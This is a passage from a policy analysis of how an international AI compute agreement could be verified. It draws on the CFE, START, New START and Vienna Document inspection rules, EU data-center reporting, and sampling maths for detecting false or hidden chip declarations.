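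The numbers are also harder to read. A chip's number is usually on a part inside the server, under a heat sink or cooling plate, and inspectors can't open thousands of servers. Software can report the numbers much faster, but the operator controls the software and could make it report false ones. New START's practice of repeating a missile's number on its canister suggests a compromise. Each server and rack would have its own label linked to the chips inside, and inspectors would read many labels but open only a few servers. Because an operator could still remove the chips and leave the label in place, inspectors would rely on seals and on choosing at random which servers to open.

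Identifiers also reveal where chips came from. A state that obtained chips in breach of another country's export controls would reveal the breach by declaring their identifiers, so it might leave those chips off the list even if it was well below any cap. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips declared in the first exchange, though the exporting country might be reluctant to reward smuggling.

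### The EU's energy database

The European Union already requires data centers to file yearly reports. The rules entered into force on 6 June 2024 and apply to operators of data centers with an IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). EUDCA, the European data center industry's association, says the threshold refers to installed IT power and that the first reports were due on 15 September 2024. At Omaha's present ratio of computing capacity to power, 500 kilowatts would support about 420 H100-equivalents. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover most clusters relevant to a compute agreement, along with many data centers that have no AI chips.

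The fields overlap only partly with the draft entry above. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) begin with the data center's name, owner and operator. EUDCA counts seven items on the site and its operation, including location and whether a company runs the data center for itself or rents out space. Operators also report 18 energy and sustainability indicators, such as IT power demand, total energy use, water and reused heat, along with two figures for server and storage capacity and four for data traffic. No arms control treaty would require this much energy data. For a compute agreement, the main gap is chips, since the scheme doesn't cover their models, quantities or serial numbers. A hall of AI servers could therefore look much like a hall of ordinary ones in the database.

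The two systems also differ in who sees the data. Operators report to the European database, and the European Commission publishes the data in aggregated form. Treaty partners gave each other the details of each site. The US Department of State's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists START notifications whose contents the parties could also make public after three months.

The European rules may become more open. A draft from the European Commission (2026) would create an energy label for each data center, showing the center's name, type, operator and location. Uptime Intelligence, a research firm that advises the industry, considers the simplified label broadly acceptable to operators in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), which gives 23 April 2026 as the deadline for comments. If such labels became law, European governments would find it hard to argue that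 the address and operator of an ordinary commercial data center are too sensitive to share with a treaty partner.

For the example state, a civilian scheme like this would be a good start. The administration would already know which companies to ask, and the companies would have someone whose job is to fill in the forms. The administration would still have to add the fields on chips and collect reports more than once a year.

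### How quickly a list goes out of date

Suppose a list is complete on the day it describes, and the state's computing capacity then grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, capacity is *g*^*t* times what the list shows, so the list covers *g*^(−*t*) of the current total and omits 1 − *g*^(−*t*).

Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a state that listed 2 million H100-equivalents on 1 January would have 5 million a year later, 3 million more than its list showed. The table compares that rate with a slower and a faster one.

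| Age of the list | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 3 months | 10% | 20% | 27% |
| 6 months | 18% | 37% | 47% |
| 12 months | 33% | 60% | 71% |

These figures are for the last day before a new list. On an average day, if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, a yearly list would be missing about 35 percent of capacity and a six-monthly one about 20 percent. Exchanging full lists twice as often would help, but much less than New START's five-day notifications would, if states sent them.

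A national total may grow more slowly than the leading supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues looked at the leading machines, where each new record replaces the last, while the total also includes hundreds of older and smaller sites that may hardly grow. Export controls or a shortage of electricity can slow a country's growth further. But a country that has just begun to build could grow tenfold in a year from a low base.

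More recent figures for the largest sites suggest growth at least as fast. Epoch AI reported a ten-month doubling of record IT power, which amounts to growth of 2.3 times a year for power alone. If computing capacity per megawatt also rose by half each year, capacity at the record sites would grow about 3.4 times a year. The rise in capacity per megawatt is an assumption, though Omaha's projected path would require a similar rise.

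If a treaty cap held the state's total capacity constant, *g* would be 1 and the national figure on the list would stay correct. The entries for individual sites would still go out of date as operators moved chips between sites or replaced old ones. Frequent updates would then matter mostly to inspectors who need to know what a particular building should contain.

### Notice before construction

States can report new data centers before any chips arrive. Under START, a state had to give 30 days' notice before a new facility began any activity with listed weapons, and 90 days' notice of a new missile factory, so that the other side could prepare to monitor its gates permanently. It also had to report when it began to build a silo and the date digging started. The silo fell under the treaty's limits once builders finished digging and pouring concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever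 came first. The 12-month rule prevented states from keeping silos almost finished for years without counting them.

The same timing rule would suit data halls. A hall would be listed as "under construction" when groundwork begins. It would count as available space once its substation is connected or a fixed period has passed, even if the owner said it was unfinished. That period might have to be longer than 12 months for a large campus.

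The greatest benefit of such a rule is that hidden construction becomes a violation sooner. With only a yearly list, a state that starts building an unlisted data center in February has broken no rule until the next exchange, and it can always say that it planned to list the site then. If the state had to report groundwork within five days, a satellite image from March would already be evidence of a violation, and other states could raise the matter long before the first chips arrive.

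States would have to give notice of planned chip deliveries as well as new buildings, because much of the growth in computing capacity comes from better chips. With chips like its present ones, Omaha would have about 332,000 H100-equivalents at its projected 2028 power, 63 percent fewer than Epoch AI projects. The notice could be due perhaps 30 days ahead and would have to cover chips that replace old ones in existing halls. New START's notice of missiles leaving the factory is a useful model because it gave the missiles' type, number and identifiers. The exporting and importing countries could each send a notice of the chips, and the two notices should match.

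Plans are less reliable than counts. Companies announce data centers that they never build, and deliveries slip. The Vienna Document and START both dealt with uncertain plans. Under the Vienna Document, states tell each other each December which major weapons they plan to deploy in the coming year, and whether these will add to existing ones or replace them. Under START, each side sent an explicitly non-binding yearly plan for its deployed weapons. It had to correct the plan only if it was going to end the year with more weapons of some type than planned. The correction was due at least 30 days before the change in activities that would take it past the planned number. The same rule would work well for data centers, because delays are common and harmless, but other states would want to know about a sudden addition.

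### What a correct count would tell

Even if every entry were accurate and current, other states would know a country's computing capacity but only roughly what its AI can do. One reason is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year, then after two years A's 126,000 H100-equivalents could do what would have taken 504,000 at the start, but its entry would be the same.

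Another reason is that a model can often answer better if it uses more computing while it works on a question (inference-time computing). Two states with identical lists could therefore have AI of quite different strength, depending on how they divide their chips between training new models and running existing ones. A state could also shift chips from customers to its own research within hours, and no field in the draft entry would show it.

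Chips also differ in ways that a count of H100-equivalents doesn't capture, since that unit usually compares peak operations per second. Two chips with the same peak speed may have different amounts of memory, and one may read from its memory much faster, which matters a great deal when a model is answering questions. Slow connections between chips can make a large cluster poor at training a single model even if it is good at running many separate ones. A data sheet for each chip model, like the Vienna Document's for weapons, could include memory and connection speeds. That would solve much of this problem, but it would not account for better algorithms.

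Arms control treaties never measured military power either. The CFE Treaty counted tanks regardless of how well their crews were trained. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead however many weapons it carried, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Negotiators chose things that inspectors could see and count, and that a state would need in large numbers for the attack the other side feared. By that standard, AI chips are a reasonable choice as long as the most capable AI needs a great many of them.

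The reply is weaker for a cap that is meant to last. A tank declared in 1992 was about as dangerous in 1995, so a ceiling on tanks stayed meaningful for years. With the halving assumed above, a ceiling on H100-equivalents would allow eight times as much AI work after three years. The parties would have to lower it regularly, or accept that it limits how fast a rival can grow but not how advanced its AI becomes. This is less of a problem for a list meant for reassurance or early warning, because its users mostly want to know whether a rival is suddenly building far more than before.

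## Inspections of listed sites

The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* allowed other states to visit a declared site and count what was there, and the inspected state could not refuse. It could delay a visit only because of force majeure, such as a natural disaster, or because it was already hosting as many inspection teams, in the country or at the site, as the treaty required it to accept.

### A CFE inspection by the clock

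The hours below assume the shortest permitted notice.

| Hours after notice | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspecting state announces a visit but doesn't name the site |
| 3 | Deadline for the inspected state to acknowledge the notice |
| 36 | The team arrives at an airport or border crossing |
| 37 to 52 | The team names the site, 1 to 16 hours after arriving |
| 61 at the latest | The team reaches the site, within nine hours of naming it |
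| Next half hour | The team receives a site diagram and chooses an object of verification |
| Next hour at most | The escorts brief the team |
| Up to 48 hours at the site in all | The inspectors count, and both sides sign a report |

The notice narrowed the choice of site without naming it, because it had to give the point of entry and each state had assigned its declared sites to particular points of entry. If the example state divided its 200 data centers evenly among four airports, it would know from the airport named in the notice that the inspectors were going to one of 50 sites.

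At the briefing, the escorts had to explain any difference between the latest declared numbers and what was on the site. They had to say where any missing tanks were temporarily located, and where any extra tanks had come from, when those had left and arrived, and how long they would stay. If more than 15 percent of the declared number was missing, inspectors could check the explanation by going next to the place where the state said the equipment was. For example, if a regiment had declared 40 tanks and only 31 were there, the team could travel on to see the other nine.

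This right to follow missing equipment would be very useful for chips, but a 15 percent threshold would be too high, since 15 percent of operator A's capacity is 18,900 H100-equivalents. A fixed threshold, such as the 5,000 suggested above for notifications, would again work better.

A CFE team had up to nine inspectors, who could split into three groups. They could go anywhere on the site except areas that belonged only to another object and places where the state could limit access. They brought binoculars, cameras, tape measures and laptops, and looked at equipment only closely enough to confirm its number and type. If something was unclear, the escorts had to explain it on the spot. If the explanation didn't settle the question, both went into the report with any photographs. The inspection was complete once both sides had signed the report, which gave their governments an agreed record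 of any remaining disagreement.

The team could then go straight to another site. The treaty allowed 48 hours for the first inspection, 36 for each later one, and up to ten days in the country overall, so one trip could include six inspections.

START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required inspectors to give 16 hours' notice of most inspections without a fixed date and to name the site 4 to 24 hours after landing. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required them to name it within four hours of landing.

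### How many visits a state had to accept

The CFE Treaty set each state's passive quota as a percentage of its objects of verification. The quota was 20 percent for the first 120 days, when nobody had yet tested the lists. It fell to 10 percent a year for the three years in which states reduced their weapons, rose to 20 percent for another 120 days so that inspectors could check the new levels, and then stayed at 15 percent a year.

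For a state with 200 objects, this means 40 visits in the first 120 days (one every three days), then 20 a year, then another 40 in 120 days, and finally 30 a year. Counting the campus as four objects and every other site as one would give the example state 203 objects, which hardly changes the totals. Challenge inspections of unlisted places came out of the same quota, so in the final period at most 30 visits a year could go to listed sites.

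The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an American commentary on START, lists 12 types of inspection, including three kinds of exhibition at which one side showed its weapons to the other. Four types had yearly quotas. Together, these allowed each side 28 inspections a year, with no more than two of the same kind at any one facility: 15 to check updated data or look for secret missile assembly at plants on an agreed list, ten to check how many warheads a missile carried, and three to make sure that closed facilities were still closed.

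New START reduced the total to 18 inspections a year and the number of types to two. Each side could make ten Type One inspections, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. Inspectors checked the declared data for the base and counted the warheads on a deployed missile or the nuclear weapons on bombers. The eight Type Two inspections covered non-deployed items at other places, such as storage sites, and confirmed that closed facilities had stayed closed.

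According to *Verification of New START* (2010), an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, a Type One visit collected the information that had taken two visits under START. The number of Russian facilities had also fallen to 35 from about 70, some of which were in other former Soviet republics. New START's 18 visits equaled 51 percent of the number of facilities, compared with 40 percent for START's 28 visits. The smaller quota gave better coverage mainly because there were fewer facilities to inspect.

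Under the Vienna Document, a small team can make an evaluation visit to check what a state has reported about one of its units. The 1999 version requires a state to accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reports, or part of 60, up to 15 visits. A list of 200 entries would mean four visits a year. A state can decline a visit a limited number of times a year by replying that the unit is unavailable. These visits are probably enough for reassurance, but a state that wanted to hide something could claim that a unit was unavailable to gain time.

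### What random selection achieves

Suppose that five of the example state's 200 entries are false and inspectors visit 30 at random. They miss all five only if every false entry is among the 170 they don't visit. The chance of visiting at least one is therefore

1 − (170/200 × 169/199 × 168/198 × 167/197 × 166/196) ≈ 0.56

or 56 percent. In general, with *N* entries, *F* false ones and *n* visits, the chance is 1 − C(*N* − *F*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The next table applies the formula to each treaty's quota, as if inspectors could use every visit on any entry.

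| Quota | Visits | Chance of visiting at least one of five false entries |
|---|---|---|
| CFE, first 120 days | 40 | 68% |
| CFE, reduction years | 20 | 41% |
| CFE, later years | 30 | 56% |
| START | 28 | 53% |
| New START | 18 | 38% |
| Vienna Document 1999 | 4 | 10% |

The formula assumes that every entry is equally likely to be chosen, that inspectors visit no entry twice, and that the false entries stay false all year. If the false entries stay false for three years and inspectors draw a new sample each year, the chance rises to 91 percent. A single false entry is much safer for the state, since inspectors have only a 15 percent chance of visiting it in a year.

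In practice, CFE inspectors chose their sites freely, and good intelligence can work better than random selection. But predictable choices make cheating easier. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, proposes routine visits to top-tier AI facilities and other visits in response to an anomaly or a state's request. If inspectors in the example state used ten of their 30 visits on the ten largest sites, their chance of reaching at least one of five false entries among the smaller sites would fall from 56 to 43 percent. That reduction may be acceptable, because the largest sites matter most. Without random visits, however, inspectors would not visit the smaller sites until something looked wrong.

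Under another CFE rule, no state had to accept more than half of its yearly quota of inspections from any one other state. A rival that trusted only its own inspectors could therefore make at most 15 of the 30 visits, which would give it a 33 percent chance of reaching a false entry. An agreement between two powers would not need this rule, but one with many members would have to choose between sharing the visits fairly and satisfying the most suspicious government.

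Inspectors may also visit a false entry without discovering that it is false. They may choose the wrong object at the right site, the operator may have moved the extra chips, or the sample may be too small. If inspectors recognised a false entry half the time they visited one, the chance of catching at least one of the five would be 32 percent.

An inspection quota set as a percentage grows with the list. If the example state's list doubled to 400 entries, 15 percent would mean 60 visits, and the chance of reaching at least one of five false entries would still be about 56 percent. With New START's fixed total of 18 visits, that chance would drop from 38 to 21 percent. If the number of false entries also doubled, 18 visits would work about as well as before, because their success depends on the share of entries that are false. Fixed totals suited missile forces, which were shrinking, but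 a percentage suits data centers better while their number is growing. The inspecting states would then have to train more inspectors every year.

### Counting chips on the campus

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe what inspectors could do at a data center. They could compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, check that the chips are approved models, and confirm that total computing power is below the agreed limit. They could also look for tampering, check security, and read logs of chip activity and records of large training runs. The study draws on earlier research and informal interviews, and nobody has tested its methods against an operator who wants to cheat. It names hiding hardware and falsifying logs as the obvious ways to do so.

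*Verification methods for international AI agreements* also treats New START's few, highly structured inspections as a suggestive precedent. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes START-style visits to count chips and look for tampering.

A team that chose operator A's cluster on the example campus could start by counting racks. At eight chips per server and four servers per rack, A's 83,000 installed chips would fill about 10,400 servers in 2,600 racks, which three groups could count in an afternoon. The count would show whether the entry was roughly the right size, but not what was inside the servers.

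Inspectors need to check a random sample of servers. If a share *q* of the servers don't match the declaration, because chips are missing, fake or absent from the declared file of serial numbers, checking *m* servers gives a chance of about 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m* of finding at least one mismatch. The size of the site hardly affects this chance. The table shows how long three groups working without a break would take to check a sample if each server took 10 or 30 minutes to open, read and close.

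| Share of servers that is false | Servers to check for a 95% chance | At 10 minutes each | At 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 4,150 of A's chips) | 59 | 3.3 hours | 9.8 hours |
| 1% (about 830 chips) | 299 | 16.6 hours | 49.8 hours |

The minutes are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the CFE limit of 48 hours would be enough to detect large frauds and barely enough to detect small ones. The operator would have to shut down each server before inspectors opened it, and so would have a commercial reason to argue for the smaller sample.

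Inspectors could also read the meters on A's power feeds. If A had declared 150 megawatts and its halls were drawing 190, some of the equipment would probably be undeclared. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the computing done from energy use, but caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Meters also can't detect chips that are switched off.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar visit in more practical detail. The paper is about US export controls, and the inspectors would come from the US Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor. Before the visit, the company would hand over its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and its shipping records. Inspectors would check a random sample against these, take time- and location-stamped photographs, and write a report on any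 discrepancies.

Avellar and Grunewald also describe how someone allegedly defeated such an inspection. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of the people they meet, examine labels for tampering and make sure that the equipment works. The strongest test they mention is to verify a powered-on chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key. Inspectors can learn very little from the outside of a server, whereas CFE inspectors could usually recognize a real tank by sight.

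Physical visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest cheaper checks for the sites that inspectors can't reach. In a live video walkthrough, an auditor tells the staff where to point the camera and which rack to open. Staff can't prepare a recording for instructions they can't predict, but they may be able to use video that an AI system generates in real time. The government could also pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This would cause little disruption, since technicians at one American supercomputing center replaced only about 0.45 percent of 1,056 GPUs a year. Delivery shows that a chip was probably still in the country, but not that it was in the declared building.

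### Moving chips before the inspectors arrive

The delivery deadline of 24 to 48 hours suggests a problem with copying the CFE timetable. If an owner can remove a chip from a server and get it across a country in two days, a cheating operator could do the same with many chips during a notice period of up to 61 hours.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 undeclared H100s in 1,250 servers, and 50 pairs of technicians who each need half an hour to remove a server. At 100 servers an hour, they could remove 900 servers, with 7,200 chips, in the nine hours between the naming of the site and the inspectors' arrival. If they started when the first notice arrived, they would remove all the servers in less than 13 hours. Liquid cooling or a smaller crew would slow the work.

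Servers can be moved in ordinary trucks, so their removal is harder to spot than that of tanks or missiles. Tanks can also leave a garrison in a few hours, but a column of them is easy to photograph from above and hard to hide at its destination. Removing a missile from its silo takes special vehicles and a crew. Removing servers would still leave empty racks and loose cables, and switching off 10,000 H100s would cut A's power use by about 10 megawatts. Inspectors should therefore ask for the meter readings from the days before the notice. A drop of that size, about 7 percent of A's load, could have an innocent cause, but the operator would have to explain it.

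Installing chips takes longer than removing them, because they need power, cooling and network connections before they can work. An operator that had secretly sent its chips elsewhere could fill the racks with borrowed or fake servers in time for a visit, but would struggle to get them running. Inspectors would make this fraud much harder by insisting on seeing a sample of the servers working.

Under New START, once the inspecting side had named a site, pre-inspection restrictions stopped the other side from removing the items that inspectors were coming to check. Such restrictions are a better safeguard against removal than faster travel by inspectors. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* gave inspectors the right to read the identifier of every non-deployed missile that was at the site when the restrictions began. A data center could similarly close its loading docks to outgoing servers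 and use sealed cameras to prove it. The cameras would have to be running before the site was named, because the operator controls the docks until the inspectors arrive.

### Watching the gates

START went further at plants that assembled mobile missiles by allowing continuous monitoring. Mobile missiles are hard to count once they are in the field, so monitors counted them as they left the plant. Monitors from the other side lived next to the plant and watched its perimeter and one designated gate. Any vehicle or container large enough to hold a missile or the missile stage made there could leave only through that gate. Each side could list up to 300 monitors. The inspecting side had to give at least 30 days' notice before surveying the plant, and the host then had up to six months to provide logistic support.

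New START dropped this arrangement. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Bush administration had agreed to end monitoring at Votkinsk, the Russian missile plant, and Russia rejected American attempts to restore it. That left only the 48-hour notices of missiles leaving the plant.

The nearest equivalent to Votkinsk is a plant that makes or packages AI chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that one company, TSMC, dominates the step of packaging processors together with memory. Monitors at the gates of a few plants could therefore count most new chips before they reached any data center. But TSMC is Taiwanese and does most of this packaging in Taiwan, so two rival powers couldn't simply open their own factories to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

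Gate monitoring is harder at the data centers themselves. START's size rule let monitors skip ordinary cars, because a missile fits only in a very large vehicle. A server fits in a van, so monitors would have to check almost everything that leaves. Staffing would also be a problem, because keeping two monitors on duty around the clock takes about ten people. Covering 200 sites would take about 2,000 monitors, while covering only the ten largest would take about 100.

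Scher and Thiergart accept that routine visits may be too rare to detect chips being moved and used, and suggest security cameras and perimeter controls at declared sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require continuous on-site verification of how all declared chips are used. It cites American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. This example shows that private firms can operate with permanent inspectors, although meat inspectors work for the plant's own government, not a rival one.

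### Confirming hardware and confirming use

Counting chips can help inspectors enforce a cap on computing capacity, but not a ban on certain training runs. Even a short-notice visit would do little to enforce such a ban, because an operator can stop a prohibited run within seconds of hearing that inspectors are coming and restart it when they leave.

Baker and colleagues describe several tools for checking how data centers are used. Devices could record chips' power use or the traffic between them, and verifiers could compare the records with what the operator has declared. Verifiers could also interview staff, and whistleblower programmes could let staff report violations. Both need relatively little preparation, but the technical tools could probably be circumvented until engineers have done much more work on them.

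Scher and Thiergart describe one such method, compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done. Verifiers use a data center that both sides trust to rerun a sample of the jobs and check that the results match. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

The margin has to be very small at a large site. If A accounted for 95 percent of its capacity over two months, the other 5 percent would equal 6,300 H100s, with a combined peak speed of about 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second. Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful AI systems of 2024 took about 10^25 operations. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak speed, A's unexplained chips could perform that many in 46 days.

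Inspection of hardware is much closer to being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes physical inspections of data centers as deployable now, though they are labour-intensive and can't monitor a site continuously. The most demanding form of audit adds destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, and the paper cites an assessment that the methods and organisations for this are not yet available. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, nearly all include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only three would rerun declared jobs to check what the chips had been doing.

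## Challenge rights at places not on the list

Inspections of listed sites can reveal false entries but not missing ones. If the example state leaves a cluster off its list of 200, inspectors who pick sites at random from the list will never visit it, however many inspections they make. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore rather omit a site than misdescribe one, unless other states could also check places that aren't on the list.

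Baker and colleagues consider a verification system roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. An undeclared cluster could be inside a listed data center or in a separate building. Visits to listed sites can address the first case. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, inspectors at a missile base confirmed that there were no undeclared items there. For a cluster in a separate building, other states need evidence from outside the list and a right to act on it.

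### Specified areas under the CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty let an inspecting state ask to visit a "specified area" whose boundaries it had drawn itself. The area could cover at most 65 square kilometres, and no two points in it could be more than 16 kilometres apart. It could be a square with sides of about eight kilometres, for example, or a strip 15 kilometres long and four wide. It could be almost anywhere in the treaty's zone but could not include sites that inspectors could visit under other rules. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* notes that an area could be shaped like a doughnut, with a declared site in the hole.

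The inspectors described the area's boundaries 1 to 16 hours after landing, and could point out particular buildings they wanted to see. The rules on challenges did not require a reason. The inspected state had two hours to accept or refuse. If it accepted, it had to bring the team to the area within nine hours, or 15 in difficult terrain. The team could then stay for 24 hours, half the time allowed at a declared site. Escorts could delay access to parts of the area, but if a delay lasted more than four hours, the team could cancel the inspection.

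If the state refused, it had to provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no treaty-limited weapons. The rules on challenges did not say what this assurance should consist of, except that the state had to let inspectors see any weapons in the area that belonged to internal security forces. A refused request did not count against any quota, and the team could name another area or a declared site instead.

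The treaty capped challenges at a share of the declared-site inspections a state had to accept on its territory, 15 percent at first and 23 percent in the final period. For a state with 200 objects of verification, this gives the following limits.

| Period | All inspections | Challenges among them, at most |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 40 | 6 |
| Each reduction year | 20 | 3 |
| Second 120 days | 40 | 6 |
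| Each later year | 30 | 6 |

Every state with territory in the zone had to accept at least one challenge a year, even if it had no objects of verification. Because states could refuse, the commentary describes the quota as the most challenges a state could be expected to accept. It adds that a state that consistently refused could be said to be acting in "bad faith".

Six areas of 65 square kilometres total 390 square kilometres, less than 0.1 percent of a country the size of Spain. Inspectors could not use challenges to search a whole country, so they needed a good idea of where to look before making a challenge.

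If a data center treaty copied the percentage rule, a state could reduce the number of challenges it might face by hiding sites, because that number depends on the length of the list. If the example state declared only 100 of its 200 sites, it would have to accept 15 inspections a year, of which at most three could be challenges, half as many as if it had declared every site. A fixed number of challenges would avoid this, as would a number based on other states' estimates of the state's total computing capacity.

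### Narrower and wider rights in the other agreements

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, START allowed suspect-site inspections only at plants on an agreed list, and only to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles or their first stages. Inspectors could not use this right to visit some other factory that had drawn attention in satellite images. Nor could they use START's three visits a year to closed facilities, because those were limited to places that had once been declared.

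A compute agreement could use START's approach for places that hold no AI chips but could easily receive them, such as cryptocurrency mines and empty halls with large power connections. The parties would agree on the list in advance, so owners would know a visit was possible, and a visit wouldn't amount to an accusation. But this approach would not help against a cluster in a building that nobody had thought to list.

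New START gave inspectors no right to visit a place that the other side had never declared. They could visit only listed sites and formerly declared ones, including two American air bases that were due to leave the list once their bombers had been converted to non-nuclear use. If one side suspected a hidden missile elsewhere, it could raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission and look with its own satellites, which the other side had promised not to interfere with or use concealment to defeat.

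The lack of challenge rights at undeclared sites mattered less for missiles than it would for chips. New START's definition of a missile base includes a maintenance facility, because deployed missiles need long-term support. A secret missile force would need much of the same infrastructure, while a modest AI cluster needs a building with enough power and cooling.

The Vienna Document gives states a wider right. Under the 1999 version, a state can ask to inspect a specified area as large as an army-level exercise would need, to check that no large unannounced military activity is taking place there. The requesting state must give between 36 hours' and five days' notice, and the other state must reply within 24 hours. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Within those limits it must agree, although it can keep inspectors out of restricted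 areas and sensitive points. Since all the other states share the three inspections, early requests can use them up before a crisis begins.

| Agreement | Places open to a challenge | Number | Main weakness for finding a hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | Almost any area up to 65 square kilometres | Up to 15, later 23, percent of declared-site inspections | The state can refuse |
| START | Suspect sites on an agreed list | Part of a shared quota of 15 a year | Negotiators had to name the places in advance |
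| New START | Formerly declared facilities only | Part of eight Type Two inspections a year | No access to places never declared |
| Vienna Document 1999 | Areas large enough for an army-level exercise | Three a year | Inspectors look for military activity in the open more than for hidden equipment |

### What a challenge costs in other inspections

In the CFE Treaty, a challenge counted twice, once against the challenge quota and once against the declared-site quota. If inspectors in the example state spent six of their 30 yearly visits on challenges, they would have 24 left for the list. By the same sampling formula as before, their chance of visiting at least one of five false entries would be

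1 − (176/200 × 175/199 × 174/198 × 173/197 × 172/196) ≈ 0.48

or 48 percent, down from 56. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how strong the evidence behind the challenges is. The next table gives the chance of finding either a false entry or a hidden cluster when inspectors make 24 random visits and six challenges. It assumes that the state accepts every request, that inspectors recognise what they find, and that the suspected places are independent of one another.

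| Chance that each suspected place hides a cluster | Chance that six challenges find at least one | Chance of finding a false entry or a hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 51% |
| 3% | 17% | 56% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% |
| 30% | 88% | 94% |

Challenging an unlisted site is as useful as visiting a listed one when the chance that it hides a cluster is about 3 percent. Below that, inspectors would do better to visit listed sites, but a 10 percent chance easily justifies a challenge. This comparison treats a false entry and a hidden cluster as equally serious, and a government that worries more about secret sites would accept weaker evidence.

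If challenges count against the same total as other inspections, the inspected state never has to receive more than 30 teams a year, and the inspecting states can use any leftover challenges on listed sites. Still, a small separate quota seems better for data centers, because inspectors would then have no reason to give up an important challenge that might find nothing in order to keep a visit for a listed site. START had a separate quota for formerly declared facilities, and six extra visits a year would be a minor burden for a state that already accepts 30.

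### Evidence that could justify a challenge

Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for undeclared data centers with remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, and customs data on the movement of key components. Each type of evidence is incomplete in a different way.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A building with a large, steady load | What uses the power |
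| Chip sales records | An owner who bought more chips than it declared | Where the chips are |
| Construction | A new building with heavy power and cooling equipment | Whether AI chips will go into it |
| Whistleblowers | Possibly the address, the owner and the use | Whether the person is honest and well informed |

Combining sales records with power records helps a great deal. Suppose sales records show that a company bought 12,000 H100s, but its listed sites contain only 7,000. The missing 5,000 would draw about five megawatts if they were running. If power records show a steady load of about that size at only two of the company's 11 unlisted buildings, two challenges would cover the most likely places. The sales records alone would only have justified a question to the company, and the power records alone might have led inspectors to a cold-storage warehouse.

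Human sources could be available soonest. Scher and Thiergart estimate that spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews could contribute within a year. They also propose monitoring both the power grid and off-grid generation, but warn that a state might generate substantial power in secret. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, and 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts.

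A treaty could require the challenging state to give its reasons. This would discourage requests made only out of curiosity, and the inspected state might be able to clear up the matter without a visit. But a detailed explanation could expose the whistleblower or the intelligence method behind it. As a reasonable compromise, the challenging state could describe the suspected violation and the kind of evidence without naming the source.

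### Innocent buildings that look suspicious

Data centers typically use large, steady amounts of electricity, but so do cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. With six challenges a year, inspectors would need almost 23 years to visit each mine once.

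The number of similar buildings rises quickly as the suspected cluster gets smaller. The table draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for sites that nobody has deliberately concealed.

| Size of cluster | Approximate power | Appearance from outside | Similar innocent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant for the building | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus mines and factories |
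| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide, plus millions of mid-size commercial customers |

Nobody seems to have counted sites in the middle range, so that figure is based only on the estimates above and below it. Even so, the table shows why physical appearance is not enough for choosing which sites to challenge. If 1,000 unlisted buildings in a country fit the description and one of them holds a hidden cluster, six challenges chosen at random have a 0.6 percent chance of reaching it. If a sales record or an informant narrows the choice to 20 buildings, the chance is 30 percent.

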